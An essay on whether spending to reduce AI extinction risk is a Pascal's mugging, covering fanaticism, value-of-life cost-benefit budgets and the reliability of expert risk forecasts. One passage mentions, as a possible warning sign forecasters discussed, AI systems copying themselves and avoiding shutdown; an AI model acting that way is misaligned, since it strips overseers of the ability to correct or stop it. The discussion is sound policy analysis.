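An asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity is very unlikely, with a chance of between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI is worried about a far more likely catastrophe, but their reason for prioritizing it may still depend on a very unlikely future. For example, someone could be sure that AI will kill everyone unless they stop it, and sure that they can stop it, yet put it first only because of a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that trillions of digital minds will one day live around other stars.

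Most individuals also have only a small chance of making a difference, however likely the catastrophe is. Supporters of AI safety sometimes overlook this when they reply that their argument can't be a Pascal's mugging because the probability of catastrophe is high. One participant in an online exchange in April 2026 gave a counterexample. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay him, because he almost certainly can't affect the coin.

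The same participant still thought individuals have a reasonable chance of helping to avert an AI catastrophe, since hardly anyone is more than about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. These connections put the chance well above those in the muggers' stories. But they are weak evidence of influence, because millions of people have the same connections and many of them want different outcomes.

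Another participant replied that the answer depends on who is deciding. People arguing about what the United States should do usually assume that a determined government could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a high p(doom) means the argument isn't a Pascal's mugging, because the government has a good chance of preventing the catastrophe. An individual choosing a career can't assume they would have such a large effect. The first participant agreed. Someone else pointed out that work on AI safety also has a small chance of causing the catastrophe, which a person has to subtract from the chance of preventing it.

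### One in a million

Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them accounts for

*0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001,*

or one chance in a million. If they all decided that one in a million was too small to bother with, they would throw away a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone. It would be very odd if a project were worth doing but nobody had a reason to take part in it.

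But the average can mislead a newcomer. The first few hundred people probably take the most promising work, and the ten-thousandth may add almost nothing. Someone thinking of joining needs to know how much difference one more person would make, which could be much less than one in a million.

People routinely prepare for disasters this unlikely. A jet engine fails about once every 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes as a result. Pilots still rehearse engine failures throughout their careers, and passengers want them to.

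Voting is a closer comparison, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. In a fairly close election with ten million voters, one vote might have between a one-in-ten-million and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. If the better party would leave each of ten million people $500 better off, the total benefit is $5 billion. Even at the lower chance, a vote is worth $500 to the country, but only a two-hundredth of a cent to the voter. In a country twice the size, the chance halves but twice as many people benefit, so the vote is worth the same to the country.

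Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, concludes that it is difficult to dismiss the usual longtermist projects without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. That seems right if the only objection is that the chance is small. But airlines have records of millions of flights, and political scientists can study thousands of elections. The one-in-a-million estimate for AI safety came from dividing a made-up percentage point by a made-up number of people, and the true figure could be a thousand times lower or even negative. Those made-up inputs are a good reason to distrust the estimate, and would be just as good a reason if it were one in ten.

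### The devil's offer

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing long shots at huge prizes is harder than it looks, even though paying the mugger seems absurd. In the paper's story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket is good for a hundred years at slightly lower odds, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

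With larger steps, it takes fewer of them. Suppose a charity can certainly save 1,000 lives. At each step it can multiply that number by ten, in return for a chance of success that is 1% lower than before. After 2,300 steps the chance is

*0.99²³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000000009,*

or close to one in ten billion. The number of lives at stake has more than 2,300 digits, and the charity will almost certainly save nobody.

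Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if they approve of every step, and therefore of the final gamble. This view is more commonly called fanaticism. It holds that any chance of a good or harm, however tiny, can outweigh a sure, modest one if the good or harm is large enough. A person who refuses some step is timid. At that step, no increase in the number of lives, however large, makes up for a chance that is 1% lower. The only other possibility is to call each gamble better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

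A simple example challenges timidity, even though timidity sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a win saves 10,000 people, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. Surely that is better. A second change raises the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the rare one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the rare prize has fallen to zero, so the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who welcomed every change has accepted a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for saving more lives, which is the kind of trade a timid person must refuse at some point.

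### Could fanaticism be right?

In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) accepts that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a certain but modest one. He imagines that $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. By expected value, it is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this conclusion intuitively wrong, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

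He first questions the intuition, since people are bad at judging small risks. In one study, many thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He then argues that doubling everything at stake in two options should not change which is better. Opponents of fanaticism must either deny this or accept that a tiny difference in probability can outweigh any difference in the number of lives.

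In his most striking argument, Wilkinson imagines Dana, who would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving any number of people. She judges outcomes by the total good in all of history, and she is very unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley more than 3,000 years ago. Wilkinson shows that if her uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, a long shot with a large enough prize gives her a better chance of reaching any given total, so she ought to prefer it. Yet if she studied the Indus Valley and learned exactly how good life there was, she would go back to preferring to save the one life, whatever the answer was. It seems irrational to choose the long shot when she already knows that more information would make her reject it.

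Dana's uncertainty would have to be enormous. In Wilkinson's example, a spread of about ten billion lives would be enough. Anyone's uncertainty about the Indus Valley should be far smaller than that, but uncertainty about life on other planets might be that large.

Fanatics have a similar problem. Suppose a ticket has a one-in-two chance of saving two lives, a one-in-four chance of saving four, a one-in-eight chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If a fanatic has two of these tickets and scratches one, they would rather trade whatever it wins for the unscratched ticket, even though the two were equally good before. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view leads to gambles like this one unless it breaks an even more basic rule. They also show that reckless people will prefer any chance of an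 infinite reward, however slight, to any finite good. Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism creates problems, but accepting it does too, and I see no argument here strong enough to oblige a government or a charity to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

### Ways out, and what they cost

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to take so many one-in-a-quadrillion gambles that they could expect to win one. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are spread across countless people, so the world can gain from long shots even if most of the people who take them fail. This reply works for medical research, where one team's cure makes up for many other teams' failures, but it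 works less well for extinction, because everyone who tries to prevent it is betting on the same outcome.

Ignoring small chances is a problem because people can make any chance as small as they like by dividing it up. A 1% risk of extinction per century is about one in five billion per minute, so someone who ignored anything below one in a billion could ignore the whole risk by considering each minute separately. Each of the 10,000 safety researchers could likewise excuse themselves by considering only their own small chance of making a difference.

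A more careful version sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. But then a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, if its probability is just below the limit, is no better than a chance of creating one good life with a probability just above it. The philosopher Petra Kosonen says in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that people who follow this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either leads back to fanatical choices or gives people circular preferences.

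Another response is to cap how good an outcome can be. If no future can count for more than a trillion lives, Balfour's pint is worth at most a thousandth of a life, and the mugger can't raise that value by promising more. A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction could still be worth up to a million lives, so the cap can block the mugger's argument and still leave a case for safety research.

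However, the results are strange near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that ten billion years of happy life is almost as good as a life can get. Someone who believed this would choose a coin toss for ten billion happy years over one for 10⁸⁰ to avoid one extra second of misery if they lost. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, helping people in poverty matters less when distant galaxies are already full of happy people. A limit on how bad things can get is also harder to believe in, since the millionth year of torture seems as bad as the first.

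Ordinary caution isn't enough to stop the mugger. Suppose a cautious person squares every chance of winning, so that one in a quadrillion counts as one in 10³⁰. The mugger only has to promise a quadrillion times more. To be safe from him, a person must be so averse to risk that extra benefits eventually count for almost nothing, which again amounts to a ceiling on their value.

Risk aversion can also lead people to want to spend more on preventing extinction than someone who simply maximises expected value would. Risk-averse people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and extinction is one of the worst.

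### Which arguments about AI are muggings?

The objection is strongest against anyone who says AI safety should come first however small the chance of success. Kokotajlo, who defends longtermist projects against easy dismissal, calls it naive to put AI safety first for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction. Wilkinson's arguments might justify doing so in theory, but philosophers disagree too much about fanaticism for a funder to treat the question as settled.

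A government is in a different position. A law that cut the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point would have a one in a thousand chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is far better odds than many ordinary precautions offer. Opponents can't dismiss such a law as a Pascal's mugging, a demand to act on a minuscule probability, but they can still argue that it wouldn't work or would cost too much.

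A researcher or donor with a real one-in-a-million chance of making the difference is in a situation more like voting than like Pascal's wager. They should ask whether that figure is anywhere near right, and whether the same time or money would do more good elsewhere.

The objection also applies to some people who think a catastrophe is likely and that they can help prevent it. If they would put AI ahead of everything else only because of a slim chance that humanity will fill the galaxy, they are still relying on a tiny probability. They can check this by leaving that possibility out of the calculation and seeing whether they would make the same choice.

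## Does the case need the far future at all?

A calculation that leaves out future generations still includes eight billion living people. Governments already have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on saving their citizens' lives, and some philosophers and economists argue that it justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than any government spends now.

### What a life is worth to a government

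Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average this would prevent one death among them. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). Officials use this value to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. American agencies derive such values mainly from how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs, while European agencies more often ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death.

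The same method gives a price for a cut in the risk of extinction. The United States has 341.8 million people, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Lowering everyone's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points saves 341,800 of them on average, and

*0.001 × 341.8 million × $14.2 million ≈ $4.85 trillion.*

That is roughly a sixth of what the country produces in a year. It counts no foreigners and nobody born later.

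### A programme for one decade

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take their main probabilities for the next hundred years from Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it comes to 1.85% a decade, and the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 would put far more of the AI risk in this decade.

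Their programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, nearly all of it for biosecurity. About $176 billion would pay for measures such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, and $122 billion for a network that checks rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

Shulman and Thornley claim that all this would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They then make conservative assumptions: a life is worth only $7 million, the government pays the full cost at the start, and the benefit arrives ten years later, discounted at 7% a year. The programme is still worth $646 billion, including about $517 billion to Americans already alive. Their best guess is that it would cut the risk by 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than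 five times the cost. If they also use a more usual value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

This calculation assesses the pandemic spending separately, but not the AI spending. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Someone sceptical about engineered plagues could therefore still support those measures. There is no comparable record for AI. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would have to lower the risk by about one in 65,000 to pay for itself. That reduction seems small, but Shulman and Thornley offer no evidence about how much safety research lowers the risk per dollar.

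### Why longtermism might add little

A government that saw the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to go much further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. Shulman and Thornley imagine it paying scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, building sealed underground colonies, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund it all. Voters would remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis and commit to respecting its limits.

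They also think longtermists would lose little by this, because the best measures for preventing extinction already pass the ordinary test and later measures tend to overlap with earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second, whichever comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other removes only a quarter of a point.

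Refuges are an exception, because a bunker that lets a few thousand people rebuild civilisation does almost nothing for everyone else alive today. But some citizens care about humanity's survival and would pay towards it, as they pay to protect wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

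The argument about overlap is convincing for pandemics, where many cheap measures exist, but weaker for AI. If only a delay of several decades would make superintelligence safe, people alive now could lose an enormous amount by waiting, and the two kinds of calculation would give very different answers.

### How much of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones works out a budget for AI risk alone, starting from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year, when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones takes this as evidence that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of that size, without claiming that 4% was the right amount. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

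If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than GDP per person, which is about $86,000 according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5% to 10% of income a year. These figures are for removing the whole risk, and real spending would remove only some of it.

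To allow for this, Jones imagines a typical person who chooses how much to spend on safety so as to maximise

*happiness from the income left over + (1 − remaining risk) × value of the rest of life.*

In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, or to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable instead of half. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the budget to 29.5%.

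Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

These budgets look too high by Jones's own figures. He puts GDP per person at $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare spending per decade with a value of life expressed in multiples of one year's consumption, which would make safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

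A direct comparison gives a more modest result. Under Jones's main assumptions, even the most productive early spending reduces risk by only about 0.35 percentage points for each year's GDP spent, so $85,000 buys safety worth $35,000. The spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above about 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same $85,000 initially buys safety worth about $173,000, which again justifies a large budget.

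So the size of the risk matters more to this argument than Jones suggests. He told Gilson he couldn't say what the right number was, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well still be true, because the first few billion dollars could work far better than a model built around trillions implies.

### The number nobody has measured

Both calculations depend on how much risk a dollar removes. Under Jones's main assumptions, $400 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points for the same money, over twenty times as much. Their spending would go mostly to pandemic defences and his to AI safety, so both estimates could be right, but both are judgements.

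A newer model has the same weakness. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines an AI company dividing its computing power between building stronger systems, making them safe and serving customers during an 18-month burst of progress. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the initial risk is higher. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service. If anything like this is true, a modest loss of service would greatly reduce the risk. But Gan says the figures describe a scenario built from risk judgements and are not estimates of real probabilities.

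A defender can reply that governments often fund research without knowing what it will find, and that a first round of spending would show whether the spending works. This is a good reason to spend a few billion dollars, but committing 8% of national income on the same grounds would be reckless.

### Can the price be scaled up?

At $14.2 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $4,850 trillion, more than 150 times what the country produces in a year. Nobody could pay that. The $14.2 million figure comes from how much money people give up for a little more safety, and it stops making sense when the payment would be a large part of what they own. A person who would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death will not pay $1.42 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance, because hardly anyone has that much money.

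However, the limit applies to the size of the risk reduction, not the size of the catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $14,200 a person, or $1,420 a year over a decade, which is a lot but which people could pay. A cut of a full point would come to more than most people earn in a year, so simple multiplication overstates what they would give up. This is why Jones's model makes each further dollar of spending hurt more than the last.

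Other ways of pricing extinction give much lower totals. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives two, the world's total wealth of $487 trillion and Judge Richard Posner's value of $50,000 per life. At Posner's value, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $17 billion to the United States instead of $4.85 trillion. That is still more than the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI, so the spending would be worthwhile if it achieved such a cut.

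The method may also leave something out, because it prices only the risk to each person. A 10% chance that everyone dies poses the same risk to each person as the certain death of a tenth of the population, but many people think the first is far worse. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that American agencies should still use cost-benefit analysis for such dangers, but should publish a written explanation of their reasoning alongside it, because a result that depends on an uncertain, tiny probability of a huge loss shouldn't settle a policy by itself.

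### Should people run the risk at all?

So far the question has been how much to spend if AI is coming anyway. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when its benefits would justify a risk of extinction. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. An American's year of life is now worth about six times what that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches

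*10% growth ÷ 1% risk = 10.*

If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of happiness, the ratio rises slowly, so people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, the limit is five. Americans have already passed it, so they should switch the AI off at once. If happiness levels off as people get richer, then even at the lower risk they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

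In a second version, the risk comes all at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| How fast extra income loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk unless the value of extra income falls slowly as people get richer. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter, because people are then trading one chance of dying for another. Caring about future generations doesn't always make people more cautious, since those generations would live longer too. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan while the number of births stayed the same, a person who counted all future lives equally would accept a risk of up to 50%.

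Bostrom, whose earlier work favoured very long delays for the sake of future people, has taken this reasoning further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and give them 1,400. Launching it raises their life expectancy if

*(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,*

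which holds for any risk below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That compares launching now with never launching, which few people propose. When Bostrom assumes safety improves over time, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He recommends never launching if the danger is extreme and safety research makes no progress.

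Delaying superintelligence would let some people die whom it could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, close to 0.8% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would end all those deaths the moment it arrived, a one-year delay would save more living people than it would lose if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because new treatments take years to test and distribute. A pause that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would easily exceed the threshold, but a pause that did nothing for safety would not meet it.

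Living people care about more than their own life expectancy. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, critics objected that people also want their children to live and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the narrow view as correct, only as one part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Most parents would surely refuse a 50% chance of killing their children in return for a 50% chance of living for centuries, even if the gamble raised average life expectancy.

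The objection about delay applies to pauses and strict limits on AI development. It does not count against Shulman and Thornley's programme, which delays nothing. In Gan's model too, safety research that uses computing power diverted from customers does not change when AI advances occur.

### Other claims on the same money

A measure can be worth its cost and still not deserve to come first. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) describes a society that faces five possible catastrophes, each worth averting by itself, and shows that it may be right to avert only three. One reason is that every programme leaves people poorer, so paying for the next one is a greater sacrifice. This hardly matters for a $10 billion research budget, but it matters a great deal if AI, pandemics and climate change each require spending a tenth of national income.

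The present-lives argument is also much stronger for a government than for a charity. If Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers the risk by 0.1 points, it saves at least five million people worldwide on average, at a cost of up to $80,000 each. With their more hopeful estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. Both figures are far below the $14.2 million that an American agency will pay to save one citizen. But a donor who can save a child from malaria for about $5,000 should still buy bed nets, unless some part of the programme is much cheaper than the average. AI safety may be that part, since it needs so little of the programme's budget, but that again depends on whether the research works.

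### What the argument still needs

Someone still has to show that the danger is real. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones's models assume that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and leave out any incentives it might have to help them.

At the US government's official value of a life, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about two in a million. That is a very small reduction, but it is possible only if the risk is at least that large and the research works.

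## How well can the size of the risk be estimated?

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are at least hundreds of times higher than two in a million, but they differ from one another by a factor of a hundred or more. Anyone who wants to base a budget or a law on one of them needs a reason to trust it more than the others.

### The main estimates

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, some were experts on the risks and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. On the distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, because nobody could collect a prize after correctly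 predicting extinction.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts disagreed more among themselves than the two groups did with each other. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 12% or higher and another quarter at 0.25% or lower, a 48-fold spread, compared with an eightfold gap between the two medians. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, discussion did little to change minds on either side.

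Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed far more people, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the survey's best-known question, reproduced in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, respondents assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. That figure is not tied to a date, and it covers any future a researcher would call extremely bad. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

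The newest figures come from LEAP, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, its organisers asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold the tournament had used. Respondents answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The 2026 figures in the table are from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

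| Median chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two groups consisted of different experts, so the table can't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Still, after four years of enormous progress in AI, experts who assumed that fast progress would continue gave about the same long-run figures as the 2022 experts. They also attributed about two-thirds of all such catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with 30% if progress is slow.

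LEAP's respondents agreed much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters do not dismiss AI risk in general.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report numbers that look far more alarming. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments take no new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%, falling to 12% if "pragmatic" precautions are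 taken.

In that study, however, a harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Covid-19 cost the United States alone about 160 times that amount. The figure for AI-generated false information was 12.8%, and presumably few of the experts were picturing a million deaths. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and its medians for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi figures are therefore not estimates of existential risk, or even of mass death.

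### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament left open whether people disagreed because they had not listened to each other. To find out, the same institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and studied why they differed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking. The worried group were all experts, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and takes AI risk seriously. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

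The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start of the study, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%, 250 times as high. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

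The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life miserable, and the worried group gave 40%.

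The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers catching AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap, on average.

A low estimate did not always mean little concern. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, removing one six-hundredth of the risk would justify $10 billion of safety spending, so they could support that budget if they thought the research would achieve that reduction.

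### No past cases and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. They do not object to people making such forecasts or to companies using them privately. But a government that acts on a probability has to convince people who doubt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

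Forecasters can base an estimate on similar past events. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no event perfectly matches earlier ones, but a country leaving the eurozone for the first time has much more in common with past events, such as broken treaties and forced currency changes, than human extinction caused by AI does.

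A forecaster can also work from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. In the closest equivalent for AI, researchers try to estimate the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by comparing computers with brains. Their estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address whether people could control the resulting AI.

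Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgement and can only defend an estimate by pointing to earlier forecasts that proved right. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that nobody could verify a forecaster's skill on this kind of question.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Suppose that forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event, and that forecaster G does the same except when it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. Suppose also that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. G overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000, but the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred.

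One common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. When the true chance is 0.5%, G does worse than F by an average of

*(0.01 − 0.005)² = 0.000025.*

Across all the questions, including the 99 in 100 on which they follow the same rule, F's advantage averages about 0.0000003 per question. Luck typically shifts a single score by about 0.3, a million times as much. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes about a trillion forecasts (a million squared) to show that F is better.

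The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so it gives F a larger advantage of about 0.000025 per question. Detecting that advantage would take about a hundred million forecasts, but the whole tournament had 172 questions.

A habit of exaggerating rare risks could be detected with enough questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it couldn't, but in their example forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under either scoring rule. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. An organiser could collect that many questions about floods, coups and bank failures. But a good record on such events is little evidence that a forecaster is accurate about extinction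 by AI, so the lack of comparable events is still the main obstacle.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Logarithmic scoring also discourages very low forecasts, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor are less persuaded by the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, and they add that the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

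### What the state owes the people it restricts

Their objection is political as well as statistical. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would hurt companies and researchers who rely on such models. The government would owe them a fuller explanation than that the median expert put the risk at 3%.

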